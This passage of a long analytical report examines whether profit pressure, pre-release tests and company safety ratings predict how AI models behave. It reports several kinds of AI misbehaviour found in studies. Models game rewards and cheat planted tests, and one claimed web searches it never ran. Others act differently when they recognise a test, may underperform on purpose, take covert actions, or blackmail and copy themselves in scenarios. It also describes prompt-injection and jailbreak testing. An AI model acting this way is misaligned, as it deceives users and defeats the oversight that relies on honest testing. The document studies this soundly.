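| Small | −2.28 (1.88) | −2.78 (0.94) | −4.19 (0.46) |
| Medium | −0.85 (0.81) | −1.80 (0.64) | −2.72 (0.16) |
| Large | 0.02 (0.99) | −0.69 (0.58) | 0.73 (0.14) |

The middle column matters most because it compares each airline with itself in better and worse years. For small and medium airlines, the link between profit and safety became stronger in this comparison, which suggests that it isn't only a result of some airlines having good managers who both make money and prevent crashes. (Even the small airlines were large by industry standards, because the study left out commuter carriers.) For the largest airlines there is no clear effect on accidents, although the accident data are too limited to prove that the groups differ.

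The incident figures cover only 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986 and depend on what the airlines reported. Among large airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents, which may mean profitable airlines report more conscientiously. Rose points out that if struggling airlines hide incidents, the true effect for small and medium airlines would be stronger than the figures show.

A shortage of money could make an airline less safe in several ways. An airline that can't borrow may postpone maintenance or training. One close to bankruptcy has less to lose from a crash, because its owners won't pay the full cost. Rose's data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

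A later study by Peter Madsen at Brigham Young University examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, the likelihood of an accident was 7% lower. An airline far below its goal should therefore be safer than one that almost reaches it, whereas Rose's results suggest the opposite. The periods and measures differ, so both may be right. Madsen suspects that companies close to a target cut back on safety without consciously deciding to. If so, an AI developer might be most tempted to shorten its tests when launching on schedule would just meet a revenue goal, even if it had plenty of money.

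### Nuclear plants under competition

People fear not only that AI companies will lack money, but also that the desire for profit will override safety even at well-funded ones. US nuclear power offers a good test of the second fear, because about half of the country's commercial reactors switched to a different set of incentives.

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned nuclear reactors and could usually recover their costs through the prices they charged. Many then sold their plants to independent producers, which had to sell electricity at market prices. Some policymakers worried that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same period at those they kept. If yearly safety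 failures fell from 3 to 2 at the sold reactors and from 3 to 2.5 at the others, the estimate would be that the sales prevented half a failure a year. This method removes any trend common to all reactors, but it is valid only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the sales.

In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) reports that sudden unplanned changes in power (a sign of a malfunction), fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the sold plants relative to the others. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare, so it's more cautious to conclude that the sales did no visible harm than that they made plants safer. Even that is notable, because Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that the sold plants' output rose by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours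 a year in total.

Hausman thinks the profit motive explains the improvement. Nuclear plants are cheap to run, so at market prices they made a large profit for every hour they operated. A safety problem could shut a plant down for months. The new owners therefore had more to gain from good maintenance than the utilities, whose regulated prices had reduced their losses from an outage.

Her data contain no catastrophe, so she has to assume that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a disaster. She warns that the profit motive alone would never produce enough safety, because an owner's liability for a disaster is limited. Her explanation also depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. She adds that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may stop repairing it.

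The airline and nuclear results are compatible. Small airlines had more accidents when money was short, while profit-seeking owners looked after their valuable nuclear plants. For AI, this would make a struggling developer more worrying than a prosperous one if unsafe behaviour costs the prosperous one money, which is doubtful. A nuclear owner loses income when the plant stops, but an AI developer loses income when it delays a release to keep testing. A developer can also sell a model with a hidden fault for months before anyone notices. The auditors in the voluntary White House Accord can't do the nuclear regulator's job.

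Neither industry is the kind of race represented in the models, either. A nuclear plant gains nothing from being first, and an airline that cancels a flight for repairs can sell seats again the next day. The studies are good evidence about financial strain and profit, but they can't show what happens when a company thinks it could lose the whole market by being careful for a year.

### When large budgets would make AI safer

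Developers with large budgets can reply that the same money pays for safety work. The models of Armstrong and Stafford don't allow for this, because the competitors in them have no budget to divide. *Information Hazards in AI Races* has each competitor divide its resources between improving a technology's performance, which helps it win, and making the technology safe. A bigger budget can then pay for more of both, though the reply succeeds only if several conditions hold.

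Safety research would have to make precautions quicker to carry out as well as more effective. Suppose it halves how much each precaution slows every team in the first model. A rival then has to give up twice as many precautions to overtake the leader, so the leader can choose s = 2Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the same as if the lead had doubled. An automated test that takes a day instead of a month would have this effect. A developer in a close race might not use a thorough test that takes three months, however much it spent on inventing it.

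Safety work would also have to keep up with the difficulty of the problem. Suppose the chance of a serious fault is H/(H + S), where H is how hard the model is to align and test and S is how much the developer's safety work has achieved. With H = 1 and S = 4, the chance is 0.2. If the developer then spends ten times as much on everything, and safety work achieves 3.2 times as much but the more capable model is 6.3 times as hard to align and test, the chance rises to 0.33. If safety work instead achieves 6.3 times as much and the model is 3.2 times as hard to align and test, the chance falls to 0.11. Safety's share of the budget is the same in both cases.

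In the unfavourable case, the developer could hold the chance at 0.2 only by increasing its safety spending much faster than its capability spending. If safety progress grows with the square root of spending, the safety budget would have to grow fortyfold while the capability budget grew tenfold. A developer that began by spending 6% of its budget on safety would end up spending about 20%. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how fast safety or capability progress grows with spending.

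The developer must also act on what its safety work finds. The chance of releasing a faulty system is p × [u + (1 − u) × r], where p is the chance that the system has a fault, u is the chance that tests miss it, and r is the chance that the developer releases the system despite a known fault. If p is 0.3, u is 0.5 and r is 0.1, the result is 0.165. Suppose new money pays for better tests, which cut u to 0.2. If the investors who supplied it also want a quick return, and their pressure raises r to 0.5, the chance rises to 0.18 despite the better tests. Hausman's results suggest preventing this by making the release of a system with a known fault worse for the developer than a delay.

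Finally, a developer's spending affects its competitors. A company in second place may have an excellent safety team, but if its large budget brings it closer to the leader, the leader may cut its own precautions for fear that the second company will cut corners to win. In the simple model, the leader's precautions determine the outcome. If the leader could be certain that the second company would always take full precautions, it could take them too, however small its lead. A public promise isn't enough for that, especially after several companies have weakened their pledges to pause. The second company would have to let outsiders check its precautions and publish what they find, while it could still win by dropping those precautions.

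## Do tests before release predict how a model behaves afterwards?

Outsiders who check a developer's precautions will look largely at its tests. Public ratings already reward testing, but developers deserve that credit only if the tests predict how a model behaves after release. OpenAI published some of the best evidence on this in 2026. It concerns how often released models misbehave in everyday use, which is a very different problem from the release of a powerful system that pursues the wrong goals.

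### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment simulation, a method OpenAI introduced in June 2026. The researchers take real conversations between users and an existing model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then reads the replies and counts each kind of failure, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. If 20 replies in 100,000 contain a particular failure, the forecast for real use is the same rate. After the release, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

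The study tested the method on four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4, the newest, covered 20 kinds of failure and were fixed before the real rates were examined, although the method had been updated after the model came out. The forecasts for the other three releases were retrospective.

When a failure became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time for forbidden content and 84% of the time across all categories. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, covers only forbidden content and was right 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

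The forecast and actual failure rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but any forecast that separates common failures from rare ones would correlate well, because some failures are thousands of times more common than others. A harder test is to compare the simulation with a baseline that uses no testing and assumes the new model will fail exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories and was no better on average. Williams and colleagues had registered in advance a prediction that the simulation would do better, and they reported that the prediction failed.

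The simulation gave the better prediction in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This is encouraging, because developers need tests mainly to find out what has changed. But a developer can't know before the release which categories will change that much.

A simulation run before release can reveal a failure but greatly underestimate how often it will occur. GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while telling users that it had searched the web, a form of reward hacking that the researchers call calculator hacking. They found that a simulation would have revealed this before release. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

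To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Any remaining difference from real use had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that didn't respond as the real ones do. The environment was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Improving the environment is an engineering problem that OpenAI may be able to solve, but the experiment left out the hardest cases. It used conversations from ordinary ChatGPT users and excluded business customers, attached files and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

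### A version that outsiders can run

Other researchers can't use this method as it stands because they have no access to OpenAI's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. They took about 100,000 of these, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and counted failures in 19 categories. They then compared the failure rates with those in real use, which they estimated from at least about 200,000 private conversations per model.

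For GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Across all five models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65. The conversations were two or three years old and most were very short, so even this much accuracy is surprising.

Suppose the test finds a certain failure once in 10,000 conversations. At 10 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 1,000 failures a day. With the average error, which is threefold, the real number could be as low as about 330 or as high as 3,000. Sheahan and Carroll needed a factor of about 11 to cover 95% of the forecasts, which widens the range to between about 90 and 11,000 failures a day.

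Whether the forecast is accurate enough depends on the decision. A developer can easily use it to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to determine whether a model meets a limit of one failure in 10,000, unless the test result is far below that limit. The forecast also ranks models only moderately well. The rank correlation between the five models' order on WildChat and their order in real use, calculated within each category, averaged 0.57.

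The method did much worse in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll linked most closely to agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. These categories include lying about tools, misrepresenting finished work and fabricating facts. Raw errors there were about 37 times larger on average than in the other categories. If a forecast about ordinary chat were off by a factor of 2, an error 37 times larger would be a factor of 74, so a forecast of one failure in 10,000 could mean one in 135 or one in 740,000. A few enormous misses probably account for much of this average, since 95% of all the forecasts were within a factor of 11. Still, developers would most want these forecasts to be accurate, because agents can delete files and send emails.

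OpenAI tested its own models in both studies and used one of them, GPT-5 Thinking, to judge the replies. The same judge assessed the simulated conversations and the real ones. If it overlooks a certain kind of deception, that deception will be missing from the forecast and from the real rate, and the two will agree perfectly. The studies therefore measure how well OpenAI can forecast its judge's verdicts. How well those verdicts match what a careful human reader would find is a separate question. (Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies, but they had no private data from the others to check the results against.)

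Tests before release can also miss rare failures because the sample is too small. A sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a failure that happens three times in 100,000. For a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, the developer would need a sample of about 30 million to have the same chance. If the model has 10 million conversations a day after release, that failure would occur about once a day, and the developer would probably not have seen it in a test of 100,000. This may not matter much if the failure is a rude reply, but it matters a great deal if an agent sabotages somebody's computer system.

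### What most safety tests measure

Deployment simulation is unusual because it tries to estimate how often something will go wrong. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 published sets of safety tests and found that most can't do this. In 81% of them, the researchers had decided in advance which risks to look for and how to provoke them, so they were unlikely to find a new kind of failure. Only two of the 210 looked for failures that nobody had foreseen. About 79% measured safety only as the share of answers that passed or failed, regardless of how bad the failures would be. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. About a third stated which risks they left out.

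Pass rates can mislead even when accurate, because they don't reflect how often each situation comes up. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, but requests for sexual content were over a hundred times more common in WildChat. Their formula gives about 11 unrefused requests about self-harm per million conversations, and about 9,000 for sexual content. Their table shows 1,200 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula. The self-harm cases could still be the more serious problem, so the calculation also has to include severity.

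Fixed tests have other uses. Williams and colleagues consider difficult, artificial prompts essential for finding rare but serious faults, since a sample of ordinary conversations contains few such faults. A failure reveals a fault that the developer can investigate, even if nobody knows how often it will appear in use, and is much stronger evidence about the model than a pass.

In many tests, a model reads a description of a situation and says what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are unlikely to represent how an agent built on the same model behaves. In one of their examples, the model reads that an email has announced its replacement and that it has the means to copy itself, and then has to say whether it will. An agent working at a real company would find that email among lunch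 plans, file lists and a fire safety policy, with nobody pointing out the opportunity or asking a question. The agent can also choose from thousands of actions rather than a short list, and it sees the results of each step before it takes the next.

The test also works only if the model can predict its own behaviour and reports it truthfully. Psychologists face the same problem with questionnaires, so they check whether people who describe themselves as outgoing behave that way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say their evidence against such tests is preliminary and the question is still open.

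An experiment with six leading models partly supports their argument. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked the models questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals, both directly and through three kinds of scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a task among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. Switching the same questions between multiple choice and free answers changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods.

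These averages hide large differences between models. On the flattery questions, the task-splitting scaffold lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. A rater comparing the two companies' models could get a different answer depending on which product the models were part of. The results were also too uncertain to justify combining the four tests into one safety score, and Gringras advises against basing release decisions on such a score. Because the models in this experiment only answered questions, it can't show how well their answers predict what agents do with real files and accounts.

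Some evidence suggests that the right tests can improve a model's behaviour in use. After one of its long-running models misbehaved during internal use, OpenAI paused that use and built tests from the failures it had seen. OpenAI says that progress on these tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use, but it gives no figures. Such tests can be built only after something has gone wrong, so they are of little help with failures that would be unacceptable even once.

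### When a model recognises the test

All of these tests are harder to interpret if a model can tell it is being tested. This ability, called evaluation awareness, is now very common. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, when a model was asked whether it was being tested, it correctly identified standard safety tests 98.9 to 100% of the time. Deployment simulation largely avoids this problem in chat because it uses real conversations. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected they were being tested about as often in the simulation as in real use.

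On 3 December, OpenAI published newer findings in *How we measure alignment* (2026). According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they draw on a November study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. The study compared six models in a test with the same models in similar situations from real Codex use. The test checks whether a model respects warnings it meets while working. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5% of real ones.

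All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although a model that recognises a test might be expected to behave better. The result seems to depend on how a model interprets the test's purpose. When models correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they mistook it for a test of resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time. Presumably they took the warning for the attacker's trick and ignored it. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases with real ones only roughly, so some of the gap may have other causes.

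An earlier experiment found the opposite effect. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models not to deliberately withhold or distort information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that such covert actions fell about thirtyfold in tests, from 13% to 0.4% in one of the models. But covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' reasoning, and rarer when they added such remarks, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests.

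A developer can't correct its results just by adding a safety margin, because it doesn't know whether the test makes a model look better or worse than it does in real use. Test scores are also less reliable for comparing models. In the November study, the gap between test and real use varied by 27 points from one model to another, so two models with the same test score could behave very differently in use.

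### Why this matters most for the most capable models

A simple calculation shows how awareness can produce apparent progress. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and in 0.1% of those it recognises as tests. The measured rate is then

k × 0.1% + (1 − k) × 2%

where k is the share of tests it recognises. These figures are invented.

| Share of tests recognised | Misbehaviour measured in tests | Misbehaviour in real use |
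|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.62% | 2% |
| 60% | 0.86% | 2% |
| 95% | 0.20% | 2% |

If each row is a new generation of model, test results improve eightfold while nothing changes for users. In the earlier formula, u, the chance that tests miss a fault, has risen.

More capable models seem to recognise more tests. Infobae reports OpenAI's finding that models' ability to spot tests grows with each generation, because stronger models more easily notice invented data, inconsistent replies from tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke them. A test that seemed realistic to one model may therefore look artificial to the next. Training meant only to improve capabilities may also contribute. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that "metagaming", their word for reasoning about how a task is scored or supervised, increased during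 such training in OpenAI's o3 and later models.

Researchers also know less about k in the strongest models. They usually estimate it from what a model writes in its reasoning or says when asked, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. Under safety frameworks, the results of such tests determine when stricter safeguards apply, so a developer could then release a dangerous model with safeguards designed for a weaker one.

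More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they are hardest to build for agents. Replaying a chat requires only its text, while replaying an agent's work requires convincing imitations of every file, website and program it uses. Poor imitations make the forecasts less accurate, as they did for calculator hacking, and help the model recognise that it is being tested.

Developers are starting to apply the method to agents anyway. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model OpenAI released in September, includes forecasts of misbehaviour based on simulations of the company's internal Codex use. Williams and colleagues suggest that system cards report both the forecasts made before a release and the rates measured afterwards. Raters could then credit developers for accurate forecasts.

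## Do higher-rated developers make better-behaved models?

If safety ratings are a useful sign of alignment, models from highly rated companies should misbehave less in tests that outsiders run. No published study seems to have checked company ratings against the later behaviour of the companies' models. But independent testers compared many models in 2026, and a little arithmetic is enough to compare their results with the AI Safety Index. The Index's top three companies mostly make better-behaved models than the rest, with one large exception. It's much less clear whether you can learn anything from a company's grade that you couldn't learn by testing its previous model. All of this evidence concerns misbehaviour in tests, which is the easiest of the three outcomes to observe.

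### Four companies and a test of reward hacking

Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios. iAfrica, citing TechCrunch, gives reward-hacking rates for models from four companies that the Index also grades.

| Company | Index score, July 2026 | Model tested | Reward-hacking rate |
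|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

The Index ranks Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. From least to most reward hacking, the order is OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind. Each company's rank differs by one place between the two lists, so the squared differences sum to 4 and Spearman's correlation is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6. Of the 24 possible orders of four companies, 5 agree with the Index at least this well, so agreement this close would occur by chance 21% of the time. Even a perfect match, the strongest result four companies could give, would occur by chance once in 24 tries.

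This is a better test than it looks in one respect, because all of these models came out after the evidence for the grades closed on 3 June 2026. Rank correlation also doesn't account for the size of the gaps, and the gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is very large.

The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, however, may amount to only a few violations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a different model, describes Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark and reports only five episodes for most scenarios. If Gray Swan ran five episodes in each of 25 scenarios for the tracker, OpenAI's 0.8% would be a single violation, and four more would bring it to Anthropic's level.

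The Beam report also shows what Gray Swan counts as reward hacking. An agent gets a task that it can complete honestly or by breaking a rule the testers have stated, for example by shipping insecure code, leaking a secret or harming other users of a shared service. Beam adopted an insecure fix that passed the tests in 6 of 44 episodes. It never went outside its permitted scope in a hacking exercise that it could solve within that scope, but it did so in 4 of 5 episodes when that was the only way to finish. A model's overall reward-hacking rate therefore depends heavily on how many scenarios cannot be completed honestly.

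### How the choice of model changes the result

The table compares a model from Flash, Google's line of smaller, faster models, with the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which is slightly unfair to Google. OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places in the tracker, so Google could rank no higher than third among these four developers with any of its models. If Google's best model had a lower rate than Grok, the correlation would rise to 0.8. A random ordering of the four developers would produce a correlation at least that high 4 times in 24.

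Adding Z.ai as a fifth company makes little difference. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* places open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst, though not as bad as Grok and Gemini Flash. Z.ai therefore ranks third of five on reward hacking, and it ranks fourth in the Index. The correlation is still 0.6, and 21 of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation at least that high.

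Google's poor result probably isn't confined to Flash. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) gave agents command-line tasks with a planted vulnerability that let them cheat, then told them not to cheat and revealed progressively more about the vulnerability. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cheated less as the instructions became more explicit. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model than Flash, cheated far more often than the others throughout, and explicit instructions didn't fix this. The Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models each ran in their own company's agent software, which may account for some of the difference.

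OpenAI's models again did well in *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026). Its two GPT models hacked 0.3 and 0.1 times per run, compared with 1.6 for GLM-5.2 and 0.8 for Kimi K3. GLM and Kimi nearly always hacked by checking which test items they had failed, writing training examples to cover them, and retaking the test. A detector flagged most runs on a function-calling test, but no model hacked on a set of competition maths problems, so a tester who used only the maths problems would have found no difference in honesty between the companies.

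The tracker and *Open-Endedness Bench* therefore both indicate that OpenAI's models rarely hack, while the tracker and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* suggest that Google's often do. The two companies' Index scores are 0.27 points apart, and their grades give no reason to expect such a large difference in hacking.

### Tests on which Google does better, and tests of something else

The tracker also measures prompt injection, where the order changes completely. Gray Swan's testers tried up to 15 times to take over each model with hidden instructions. Within those attempts, they succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If all 15 attempts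 were independent and equally likely to work, about one attempt in 650 would succeed against Argon and one in 6 against Nemotron.

Google ranks first and Anthropic second on resistance to prompt injection, so the correlation between this measure and the Index can't exceed 0.4 for the four companies, wherever OpenAI and xAI rank. The Google models tested for prompt injection are different from the one in the reward-hacking figures, so the results don't show that a single model is excellent on one measure and terrible on the other. But the company whose models rank as best behaved differs from one column of the tracker to the next.

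The reward hacking column is more relevant to alignment than the prompt injection column, because a model that hacks its reward departs from what its user wanted even when no one is attacking it. Still, an agent that obeys any instruction a stranger hides in a web page isn't aligned well enough for most uses.

Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. It built 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model did worst on prompt injection, so the partnership at least didn't keep that result from being published.

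Another ranking from the same month, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026), is less useful here than its name suggests. It combines five sets of tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. Because a model could top a ranking based only on refusals by refusing everything, the score also counts how often models answer harmless requests on similar subjects, though refusals of harmful requests get more weight. One of the five sets, built by Artificial Analysis, tests whether models still refuse when users try common tricks to get around refusals.

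Artificial Analysis chose harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or with exploiting children. It left manipulation out of the first version and plans to add deception and flattery later. The score therefore measures how hard a model is to misuse, and a model that refused every such request could still cheat on its work.

The set-up also favours companies that don't release their models' weights. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, with any filters in place, and runs open-weight models locally without filters. This is a sensible way to measure what a determined criminal would face. But when used to compare companies, it mixes up the model's own behaviour with the protection around it, and puts developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to how they trained the model.

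### Models under pressure

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models for many more kinds of misbehaviour, using 904 scenarios about honesty, safety, manipulation, robustness, acceptance of human correction, and scheming. In one scenario, a user presents a business plan whose finances don't work. When the model points this out, the user replies that they have experience at a start-up accelerator. The model passes if it stands by its criticism rather than giving in to the claimed authority. Human raters gave a sample of the scenarios an average realism score of 4.1 out of 5.

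Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a pass. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 90.0% of the scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 87.1% and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro 70.9%. Mistral Large 3 came last with 42.8%.

The 24 models include at least one from every company in the summer 2026 Index except Z.ai, so the correlation can cover eight companies instead of four. The result depends on which edition of the Index is used and on which model represents each company, since several companies have more than one in the study.

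| Index edition | Companies in both | Model representing each company | Rank correlation | Probability of doing as well by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 8 | Its best | 0.79 | 1% |
| Summer 2026 | 8 | Its worst | 0.40 | 16% |
| Winter 2025 | 7 | Its best | 0.89 | 0.6% |
| Summer 2025 | 6 | Its best | 0.94 | 0.8% |

The second row is unfair to companies with many models in the study. OpenAI's worst model was GPT-4o, from 2024, while xAI and DeepSeek had only one recent model each.

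The last row comes closest to a proper forecast, because every model in it except Meta's came out after the Future of Life Institute published the summer 2025 grades. Those grades put the six companies in the right order, except that they placed Meta above DeepSeek. The four correlations come from the same data, so they aren't independent evidence, and the highest is also based on the fewest companies.

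Nearly all of the agreement comes from the top three companies, as with the stability of the Index itself. Among the other five companies in the summer 2026 edition, the correlation between a company's Index rating and its best model's pass rate is 0.1. Of those five, Meta ranks first in the Index but fourth in the study, while xAI ranks third in the Index but first in the study. A reader could have used the grades to guess that Claude would behave better than Llama, but not whether DeepSeek's model would behave better than Alibaba's.

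A Claude model graded the answers and Claude models took the first two places, which gives some reason to suspect bias. Petrova and Burden also had people rate 50 of the conversations, and the human scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's. They tested whether Claude favours other Claude models and found the effect negligible. People and Claude agreed much less on why an answer was bad, and they rarely picked the same faults from the list provided. For ranking companies, the scores matter more than the reasons, but this disagreement makes it hard to say exactly what the ranking measures.

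### Do different tests rank models the same way?

Petrova and Burden found that a model that did well in one category usually did well in the others. They compare this with general intelligence in people and call it a general alignment factor. If it exists, a company's standing shouldn't depend much on the choice of test, and giving each company a single grade would make more sense.

Some of OpenAI's work supports the same conclusion. Sheahan and Carroll, whose WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of about three for recent OpenAI models, also used these public conversations to compare companies. They collected replies to 10,000 prompts from 15 models made by four developers, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They then compared the order of the models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving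 users or undermining oversight, in artificial conversations.

Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, and the rank correlation was 0.973. Of the 55 possible pairs of models, 53 came out the same way round. In other words, the two lists would be identical if one model moved two places. (Some points in the published Petri chart had no labels, and Sheahan and Carroll inferred which models they were from the release dates.)

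This is surprising, because most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary, and 3% of those sampled contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. A model's behaviour in everyday chats may reflect a broad tendency that also governs how it behaves when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as making up facts or refusing at the wrong moments, in which case both tests measure general quality and provide little evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour.

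The second explanation seems safer to assume. Both sets of results also show a similar trend over time, which is another reason for caution. If developers get better at removing common faults every year, any two tests sensitive to those faults will rank old models below new ones, and a list that mixes several generations will show a high correlation for that reason alone. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would help show whether this explains the correlation.

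The judge was also an OpenAI model grading other OpenAI models, a problem Sheahan and Carroll raise themselves. When they repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the check doesn't rule out a preference that OpenAI's models share.

In an independent audit, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found far less agreement between tests. They ran four well-known agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Eighteen models completed three of the four, and the benchmarks ranked them quite differently. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent carries out. It had the worst result on R-Judge, in which a model classifies records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, because it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless.

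Early in their work, Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between these two benchmarks across seven models, which suggested a trade-off in safety between them. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A correlation of 0.6 over four companies is therefore weak evidence of a real relationship.

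The audit doesn't strictly contradict the other two studies. Its benchmarks measure different things and use different scoring methods, with fixed rules for one and a language model for another. Petrova and Burden used a single judge and a similar format for all their scenarios, which tends to make results agree, so the general factor may come partly from that method. The audit also tested mainly agents, which may differ from chatbots in this respect.

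### Other explanations for the link

Suppose that highly rated companies really do make better-behaved models. Their safety practices may not be the cause.

The obvious alternative explanation is capability, since the companies at the top of the Index make the most capable models, and more capable models follow instructions better. In Petrova and Burden's results, newer and larger models usually did better than older and smaller ones from the same company, though the largest of Mistral's three models did worst. But capability can't explain everything. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 79.9% of the scenarios, nine percentage points more than Gemini 3.0 Pro, which came out half a year later.

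Greater capability can also lower a model's safety score. AgentHarm counts an agent as safe if it tries to do something harmful and fails, so a weak model can score well through incompetence. This may partly explain why Llama 3.1 8B came first.

In their audit, Wang, Han and colleagues also tested whether more capable models were safer. They measured capability with two exams of general and scientific knowledge, and measured safety in two further ways. The first used fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail somebody or leak information. Mistral Large did so in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. The second measured whether models still refused harmful requests when users disguised them with known tricks, called jailbreaks. Among models from the same company, the correlation between capability and safety was close to zero, averaging −0.14 for the blackmail scenarios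 and 0.26 for jailbreaks across six companies.

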